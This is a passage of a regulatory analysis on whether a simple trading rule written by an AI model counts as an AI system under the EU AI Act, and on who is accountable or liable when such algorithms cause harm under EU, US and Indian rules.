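The EU's AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. ESMA counts seven conditions in the full definition but doesn't explain how they apply to a fixed rule written by a model. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition treat the ability to adapt after release as optional, so a policy isn't exempt from the Act just because it never changes.

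There is a good argument that the four-line trading rule falls outside the definition. When it runs, it only multiplies and subtracts, and the guidelines exclude basic data processing that follows explicit instructions. If a programmer had written the same four lines, few people would call them an AI system.

On balance, the trading rule is probably not an AI system under the Act, because none of the inference used to build it remains in the program. Still, the Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and that exclusion doesn't clearly apply to a rule written by a model. The guidelines also consider both how developers build a system and how it runs, and building this one involved a great deal of inference. A decision tree distilled from a trained network is a stronger candidate for being an AI system, because it learned its decisions from data.

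For trading, whether a policy counts as an AI system makes little practical difference. ESMA says the Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. RTS 6 applies either way, because ESMA counts any computerised set of rules that determines part of an order as an algorithm. The Act's transparency duties could apply to the bargaining script if it were an AI system and dealt directly with human sellers. The classification matters much more for a short rule that scores people applying for loans, because the Act treats most AI systems used for that purpose as high-risk.

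### Who answers for harm

Financial regulators hold the company that uses an algorithm responsible, whoever or whatever wrote it. In the EU, a firm that trades with a third party's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for following the trading rules, and ESMA stresses that a contract can divide the work but not transfer accountability. Under the American rule, the broker is responsible for its controls even when a customer's program sends the orders. In India, SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the algorithm's provider as its agent, and makes the broker solely responsible for handling investors' complaints. An investor who runs a self-written algorithm bears its losses, according to the NSE.

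These rules settle who answers to the regulator, but they don't always determine who pays for a loss. The trading firm could try to recover money from the author model's supplier, and its success would depend largely on their contract. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It could help someone injured by a machine running a faulty authored policy, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses like the trading firm's.
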